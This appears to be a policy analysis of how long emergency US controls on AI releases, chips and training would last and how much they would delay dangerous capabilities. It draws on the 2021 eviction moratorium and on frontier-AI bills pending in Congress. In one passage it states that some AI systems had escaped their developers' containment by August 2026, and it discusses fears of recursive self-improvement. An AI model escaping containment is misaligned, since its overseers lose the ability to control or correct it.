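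A government that relies on what companies publish may think it has more time than it does. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

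### What a window is good for besides delay

While a control is in force, it can also reduce people's exposure to harm and give them time to protect themselves. Controls on releasing models, selling chips and training models do these things to very different degrees.

| Control on | Less exposure during the window | Time for protective work | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Immediate, unless rivals offer something similar | Yes, if defenders keep access | Almost none |
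| Selling chips | None from existing models | Little within a few months | Small at first, larger after years |
| Training new models | None from existing models | Yes, using existing models | About half the window if *T* is short |

A release control reduces exposure only while it is in force. Even then, the reduction is small if rival models can do the same harm, as Anthropic's tests suggested they could in the case of Fable 5.

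How much a delay helps protective work depends on how long that work takes. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software. The telecoms company Verizon found in its 2024 report on data breaches that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was released to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting. At that pace, an 18-day or 27-day hold would end before half of such flaws were fixed, while a 96-day hold would leave time to fix most of them. AI tools may have sped up patching since 2024, but they also help attackers find unpatched machines.

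Some protective work is quicker. Anthropic built its new classifier and sent it to government testers within the 18 days the export order lasted. But writing a federal rule takes at least seven or eight months by Mark and Scher's figures, so only the 385-day window would be long enough.

Defenders also need access to the model they are defending against, and the June order took that access away for at least two weeks. A staggered release, like the one OpenAI agreed to, lets approved organisations start protective work while the public waits. A voluntary delay of a few weeks may therefore be more useful for that work than an order of the same length that shuts everyone out.

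Chip controls don't protect anyone from a model that already exists, and they take a long time to slow training. Huawei lost its main chip supplier 487 days after the US blacklisted it, which is longer than the short *T*.

A halt to training also leaves existing models on sale, so it does nothing about the harm they can do, but it gives safety researchers time to study them. In March 2023 the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called for developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on shared safety protocols with outside experts. The leading developers did not pause.

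Belrose objected that safety researchers learn by testing their methods on stronger models, and that a pause would take those models away. This objection is strongest against a pause lasting years. Researchers already have more than a few months' work to do on the AI systems that had escaped their developers' containment by August 2026, and they can start it without a stronger model.

### Is a month worth more when time is short?

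Many people who expect dangerous AI soon think every month is precious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, responded to METR's assessment with "We are running out of time." RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Mowshowitz thinks that if it happens this quickly it would probably kill everyone, and that governments could stop the AI companies or the companies could choose to stop. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

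The model supports part of this view. A month is 8% of the remaining time with the short *T* and 1.5% with the long one, and developers recover less of it when time is short. But a larger share of the remaining time is not always worth more, because the value of a delay also depends on whether it lets people finish protective work. Suppose protecting the electricity grid against AI-written attacks takes 400 days. An extra month lets engineers finish if *T* is 390 days, but adds little if *T* is 2,000 days because they would finish anyway.

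If the job takes 20 years, a month makes almost no difference on either timeline. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades, so an 18-day order would be almost worthless to them unless it led to a much longer one. Someone worried mainly about hacking has less to do and could reasonably value the same 18 days more.

Rivals may also keep developing AI during an order. An order that stops only some developers delays the first arrival of the feared capability by no more than their lead over the next developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, so stopping one of them would cause very little delay. Stopping every American developer could cause a longer delay, since the best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind. With the short *T*, 218 days (about seven months) remain after a 385-day halt, so Chinese developers might reach the capability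 first if the gap was at the low end of that range.

A halt that covered new releases might also slow Chinese developers a little, because without newer American models to distil, they would have to find more of the improvements themselves. But they would have a strong reason to try, and officials in Beijing would have a reason to give them more chips. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger. A halt that included China would avoid the problem, but no president can order one under American law.

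Controls that take effect slowly, such as chip controls, are least useful when the danger is expected soon, for example in 2027. A cap on the computing power used for a training run can take effect at once, but it weakens as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, 385 days after the cap began, developers could stay under it and still train a model that would originally have needed about three times the limit.

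*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) accepts this problem and proposes that experts revise the cap regularly. It also proposes limits built into chips, a worldwide register of chips and checks on who buys computing power, so that a government could detect a banned training run. It acknowledges that some of these tools are not ready. A president who ordered a halt tomorrow would have to rely largely on what developers and data centre operators told officials.

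When *T* is long, a delay of a few months disappears almost completely, and none of these replies changes that. They show that when *T* is short, the value of a month depends on who has to stop and whether the month would let somebody finish a job.

### How far the forecasts disagree

Forecasts of *T* differ by decades. The short *T* of 390 days comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer Mowshowitz quotes. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The long *T* comes from METR's Thomas Kwa, who used an eight-parameter model in February 2026 to estimate that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. Nine months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic made many people expect earlier dates.

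Researchers surveyed about broader milestones have given later dates. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. For automating every occupation, the forecast gave a 50% chance only by 2116. The 69-year gap between two questions that sound alike suggests that answers depend heavily on the wording. The answers are also three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

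Part of the disagreement is about which event matters. AI could automate AI research years before it could do every job, because most AI research happens on computers and produces results that people can test. A policymaker worried about runaway AI research should therefore give more weight to the forecasts for 2027 and 2032 than to the survey.

The rest is largely about how well success on tests carries over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work start five doublings behind those on tests but grow as fast, they reach any given level 350 to 660 days later. Adding this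 lag to the short *T* gives roughly two to three years. If *T* were 900 days, a 96-day pause in training would leave about 19 days of delay.

Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would push the date back further. But forecasts have so far underestimated progress, which suggests an earlier date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR estimated that one model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. AI has beaten expectations on tasks a computer can check, but it still does much worse on ordinary work than those results would suggest. Both patterns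 are consistent with a *T* between one and six years, and neither narrows that range much.

The disagreement does not affect the value of the shortest windows. An 18-day or 27-day order produces less than two weeks of delay on every timeline here, even if every developer stops. A chip control that lasts 96 days achieves little on any of them, because buyers can use chips they have stockpiled. If existing models already pose the danger, the gains from reduced exposure and protective work do not depend on *T*.

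The value of a longer halt to training depends almost entirely on *T*. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research by the end of 2027 should value a 385-day halt highly, because it could delay that date by about seven months. For someone who expects it in 2032, the same halt imposed now gains about two weeks, and it would be better to save it until the danger is closer.

For some capabilities, *T* may already be zero. METR thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). AI systems can already find serious flaws in software. Once a capability exists, an order can limit who may use it but cannot postpone it. For software flaws, the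 time gained is useful mainly for fixing them before more people can find them.

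## What a fragile control costs, and how long a law would take

In August 2021 President Biden's administration issued an order limiting evictions that he doubted would survive in court, so that states and cities could pay out rental aid while the lawsuit ran. This is the clearest case of officials deliberately using the time a lawsuit takes. The order protected tenants for 23 days, and the Supreme Court's ruling against it has weakened emergency orders since.

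### Twenty-three days of protection from eviction

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords nationwide from evicting tenants who could not pay their rent. It relied on a 1944 law about communicable diseases, arguing that evicted people would spread Covid-19 when they moved in with relatives or into shelters. On 5 May 2021 Judge Dabney Friedrich in Washington ruled that the law gave the CDC no such power, but she suspended her ruling during the appeal. On 29 June the Supreme Court left that suspension in place by five votes to four.

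Justice Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote to leave the ban in place, although he thought it unlawful. The CDC planned to end it on 31 July, and he wanted the remaining weeks to allow a more orderly distribution of rental aid. He wrote that extending the ban past that date would require a new law from Congress.

The ban lapsed on 31 July, and on 3 August the CDC issued another, limited to counties with high Covid transmission, which held about 90% of the population. Biden said scholars disagreed about whether the new ban was legal, but that "by the time it gets litigated, it will probably give some additional time" to pay out the aid, according to *Biden Illegally Extends Eviction Moratorium*, an Outside the Beltway blog post critical of the decision.

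The landlords immediately went back to court. According to *The Sturm und Drang of the CDC’s Home Eviction Moratorium* (Larkin, 2021), Friedrich held that an earlier appeals court decision bound her, so her suspension now protected the new ban as well. The appeals court refused to intervene, and the Supreme Court ended the ban on 26 August by six votes to three. The ban had been due to run until 3 October, according to AP's *Biden’s new evictions moratorium faces legality doubts*.

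The 23 days were the last of 353 days on which CDC bans were in force. That total includes one month that Congress authorised and 110 days after Friedrich had ruled against the bans.

Congress had provided about $46 billion in rental aid, but states and cities had paid out only about $5 billion by the end of July. They paid about $2.3 billion more in August, to some 420,000 households. If they paid at an even rate, about $1.7 billion went out during the ban's 23 days, less than 4% of the total. Payments rose to about $2.8 billion in September, after the ban had ended, so they did not depend on it. The ban protected tenants who were still waiting for aid. AP described a Miami mother of nine whose landlord had twice refused federal aid. She hoped the extra weeks would change the landlord's mind.

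It is hard to say how many evictions the order prevented. AP put the number of people at risk at 3.6 million, but eviction filings rose only gradually after the ruling and stayed well below their pre-pandemic level that autumn. Aid, local bans and slow courts probably all helped keep filings low. The order did help households that were about to lose their homes, but the benefit was smaller than the August forecasts implied.

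Goldsmith (2021), in *The Anatomy of a Screw Up*, argued that the administration had a lawful option but made it look illegal. The Supreme Court's June order did not rule out another eviction ban, because only Kavanaugh had written that the CDC lacked the power. But Biden's press secretary and the official in charge of relief funds had both told the public that the order ruled one out. When the administration brought the ban back days later, under pressure from Democrats in Congress, it seemed to be doing something it had just called illegal.

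Goldsmith also gives the strongest defence of the order. The Justice Department defends presidents' actions whenever it has reasonable arguments, even if it expects to lose. Here it had good ones, since the new ban was narrower and the appeals court had found that the government was likely to win. No injunction blocked the ban. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, quoted in Outside the Beltway, added that a few more weeks of secure housing had moral value.

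That defence is convincing on whether issuing the order was legal, but less so on whether it was wise. The government had told the Supreme Court in June that it did not plan to extend the ban unless the pandemic changed unexpectedly, and Kavanaugh relied on that statement when he let the ban continue. Officials could argue that the Delta variant was such a change, but Goldsmith thought the government's lawyers still had reason to worry about their credibility with the Court, and about a quick defeat that would limit the CDC in a later emergency.

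### Do judges remember?

Two environmental rules help show whether judges adjust when a government gains from delay. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered power plants to cut their emissions of mercury and other toxic metals, at an estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. Plants had to comply by April 2015, or by April 2016 with an extension. On 29 June 2015, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agency should have considered the cost before deciding to regulate.

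By then most plants had installed the equipment or were about to, as an EPA official pointed out on the agency's blog the next day. The government had lost the case but kept nearly everything it wanted. An appeals court left the rule in force while the EPA did the missing analysis, which the agency finished in April 2016.

The EPA's next large rule, the Clean Power Plan of August 2015, told states to cut carbon emissions from power plants, with the first cuts due in 2022. On 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the plan, again by five to four, before any appeals court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The Court had never before suspended a regulation at that stage. The states that asked for the suspension had cited the mercury rule and the blog post, arguing that the EPA would otherwise win by default again.

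The link between the mercury rule and the plan's suspension is plausible but not strong. The Court's order gave no reasons, and the same five justices made up both majorities, so they might well have suspended the plan anyway. The plan also rested on a far larger claim of power than the mercury rule did. The Court rejected that claim in 2022 in *West Virginia v. EPA*, which is now an obstacle to AI licensing without a statute. The mercury rule probably affected when the justices acted more than how they read the law.

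The eviction case is better evidence, because the same justices heard the same dispute twice in two months. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh voted to leave the ban in place in June and to end it in August. Larkin thinks the majority went out of its way to show displeasure at having to revisit the issue.

Judges did not become stricter in the tariff cases. After a stay had kept the emergency tariffs in force for nearly nine months, an appeals court still stayed the injunctions against the tariffs that replaced them. A refund can undo much of a tariff, but companies cannot undo the installation of pollution equipment, and landlords may never collect rent from tenants who have no money. Judges may therefore become stricter mainly when the effects of complying cannot be reversed. Lost months of AI development cannot be recovered, so a president who openly relied on court delays to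 keep one AI order in force should expect the next one to last less time.

### What a defeat costs later presidents

The eviction ruling soon affected other policies. In January 2022 the Supreme Court quoted it when it blocked a rule that would have made large employers require Covid vaccination or testing, which covered about 84 million workers. In April a federal judge in Florida relied on it to strike down the requirement to wear masks on planes and trains, which rested on the same 1944 law. An appeals court later vacated that judgment because the requirement had expired, but the requirement did not return.

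The defence of using a fragile control is that judges were already starting to read agency powers more narrowly. Kavanaugh's June opinion cited a 2014 case about the EPA, and the lower courts had split over the CDC's powers before August. The tariff ruling also shows that a defeat can be limited, because it held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs but left the power to block transactions in place.

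A more basic reply is that an unused authority protects no one. Suppose an official has one untested statute and expects two emergencies. An order under the statute will last five weeks the first time, but only one week after a court has ruled against it. Using it in both emergencies gives six weeks of control, while saving it for the second gives five. If a week of control is equally valuable in either emergency, the official has no reason to wait.

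But if a week in the second emergency is worth more than 1.25 times a week in the first, saving the statute is better. If the second emergency has only an even chance of happening, the week must be worth more than 2.5 times as much. A halt to AI training could easily meet that condition. Developers later recover most of the time lost to an early pause, so a halt shortly before a dangerous capability arrives could be worth many times as much as the same halt years earlier. For a release order, the weeks are closer in value because the danger comes from a model that already exists. The case for using weak authority now is therefore stronger for a dangerous model than for a general slowdown.

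### Selective use, lost trust and sudden cut-offs

An official who can act without clear standards can also punish critics, as a judge found the government had done to Anthropic. Favouritism is harder to prove, and the secret testing process in the June 2026 executive order on AI allows for it. Heath warned in Just Security that developers and officials could restrict a model to chosen partners indefinitely.

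OpenAI's experience that summer suggests that officials already have a lot of discretion. The government asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. No published standard governed either decision. A smaller company with no contacts in Washington might have waited longer, and it would have had no written refusal to challenge in court.

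Supporters of quick action can argue that an emergency order has to be selective, because usually only one company has the dangerous model. Officials can misuse a licensing law too, but a law with written criteria gives a judge a standard for reviewing their decision, so a company that objects has a case it can win.

Trust matters because the government learns most of what it knows about new models from their developers. A company that shows officials a dangerous result and then receives an order has a reason to show them less next time. Ball and Frazier (2026) similarly say in *Kicking the Tires* that security agencies must handle shared information carefully, or developers will see cooperation as a source of leaks.

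Events since June suggest the damage was limited. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access after its 18-day order, and both it and OpenAI later told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's models in June but was testing a Chinese model alongside American officials that summer. Companies and close allies depend too heavily on Washington to stop cooperating over one order, though several orders in a year might change that.

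Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June with no chance to move their work. Advance notice would have helped them, but it would also have let an attacker use the model heavily until the deadline. One compromise is to exempt existing customers whom the company has already checked. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and could have included that exemption in its first letter.

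### Three bills in Congress

A statute would avoid many of these problems. As of 5 December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

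| Bill | Backers | Main power | When it would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Blocking dangerous models after outside testing, with no binding federal safety standards | The July version gave officials 180 days for each of three sets of rules |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Approval before an advanced model's release | Only once a regulator and outside testers are in place |
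| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Emergency halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have counted a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*). Developers would have had to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

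Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think its approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does by request.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and the only one that could limit how quickly developers improve their models or how far they automate their own research. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November that promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, with due process for companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

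None of the bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce anything it has not passed. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had three other AI bills, including John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, but no timetable for voting on them (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

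There are also reasons to expect Congress to move faster in 2027. The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that fast for Congress on any subject. In September, two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed their leaders to hold a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto, and Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements and single orders. A law that lets the government block models is possible by the end of 2027 but less likely than not.

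Even after a law passes, working out its rules can take years. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute warns that a requirement to test models before release binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

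Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, made a similar complaint about the July bill. The bill assigned a long list of rules to a new under secretary of commerce but created the position in one line of its definitions.

A statute can also weaken the government's position, because Congress can settle an uncertain power in a company's favour. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

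### Can a short order last until a law?

If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act and the president signs it on 30 June 2027, the emergency power would start almost immediately, 207 days from now. Most other measures would start at the end of 2028, 757 days from now and about a year after the earlier of the two forecast dates for automated AI research.

A halt to AI training ordered today on weak authority would probably last about five weeks. It would have perhaps a one in four chance of lasting until June, and almost no chance of lasting until the end of 2028. Trump extended his tariffs by switching statutes, but officials could not easily do the same for a training halt.

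The shorter gap is the one worth trying to cover. Congress could pass the emergency power on its own and leave the rest for later. The TikTok divestiture law, also a narrow bill, took 50 days from introduction to signature in 2024. A court might leave a narrow order in place for that long, especially after a serious incident.

The eviction ban shows how such a bridge can succeed or fail. In December 2020 Congress extended the CDC's ban by a month, days before it was due to expire. The extension also strengthened the ban in court, because an appeals court later treated the vote as a sign that Congress accepted the CDC's reading of the law. In 2021 Justice Kavanaugh gave the government 32 days' notice that it needed a new law, but the White House did not publicly ask for one until two days before the ban expired. Neither chamber had the votes, and Congress went into recess.

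Officials also waited until after their defeat to begin the investigations behind the replacement tariffs. Delay is useful only if somebody works on the replacement from the first day, and an order still in force makes that work seem less urgent. The sponsors of an AI order would do better to draft a bill and secure the promise of a vote before signing the order.

The government could also fill the gap before a law passes by pressuring companies without issuing an order. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, much sooner than any of the bills would require. If companies comply, the auditors will already be at work when Congress votes, whether or not a court would have upheld the deadline.

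### Orders that last longer or do less harm

The evidence is strongest for an end date. Kavanaugh let the first eviction ban continue because it had only a few weeks left, which gave the government 32 more days. An end date also limits what a company loses, so a judge has less reason to step in before the case is over. But it works only if officials keep to it. When the CDC brought the ban back, the Court ended it in 23 days. An order can also end too soon to be useful, since organisations need about 55 days to fix half of the software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. For a dangerous hacking model, 60 days with no automatic renewal would be reasonable.

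A narrow scope helps a control survive in court if the control is also narrow in practice. The August 2021 eviction ban applied only where Covid was spreading, but that was nearly everywhere, and the justices treated it much like the earlier ban. The June order against Anthropic covered only foreigners on paper but shut out everyone in practice. An order limited to the hacking abilities of models above a stated test score would leave most uses alone. It would also give a judge less evidence of retaliation than an order that names one company.

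Officials should state their evidence when they issue the order. Xiaomi won its case largely because the Pentagon had so little evidence, and the four-page memorandum against Anthropic failed in court in San Francisco. Commerce never published its reasons for the Fable 5 order, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's reply that weaker models did the same. Some evidence would help attackers, but the government can show it to a judge in private and publish a summary. Publishing test results is also a risk for officials, because a weak result may persuade a court to end the order sooner.

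Prompt review reduces the harm of a mistake and may also lengthen the window. The two courts in Anthropic's Pentagon cases disagreed about whether a hearing had to come before a label took effect. An order that promised the company a hearing within a week, led by officials who had not drafted the order, would come closer to satisfying both courts. It would give up some surprise only if the hearing took place before the order took effect.

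These features cannot create a legal power that the law does not grant. The eviction ban had a statutory basis, public findings and an end date, but the justices still rejected it because they thought the 1944 law did not cover evictions. Better drafting might keep a narrow order under export law in force for weeks longer, but it would probably add little time to a nationwide halt to training under the Defense Production Act.

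Ball and Frazier therefore propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a new model before general release. They argue that courts would probably reject mandatory testing under IEEPA or the Communications Act of 1934, and that the Defense Production Act's power to collect information from industry does not comfortably cover making a company hand over a model. If CAISI's published tests showed a serious hacking risk, the government's cybersecurity agency could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare.

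No court could end such an arrangement, because it is voluntary. Its weakness is that developers can refuse to take part, though Ball and Frazier expect fear of headlines about a cyberattack to keep most of them in. That is reasonable to expect if the delay is three weeks, but not if it is six months, because a delay that long would hurt a company far more than a bad headline.
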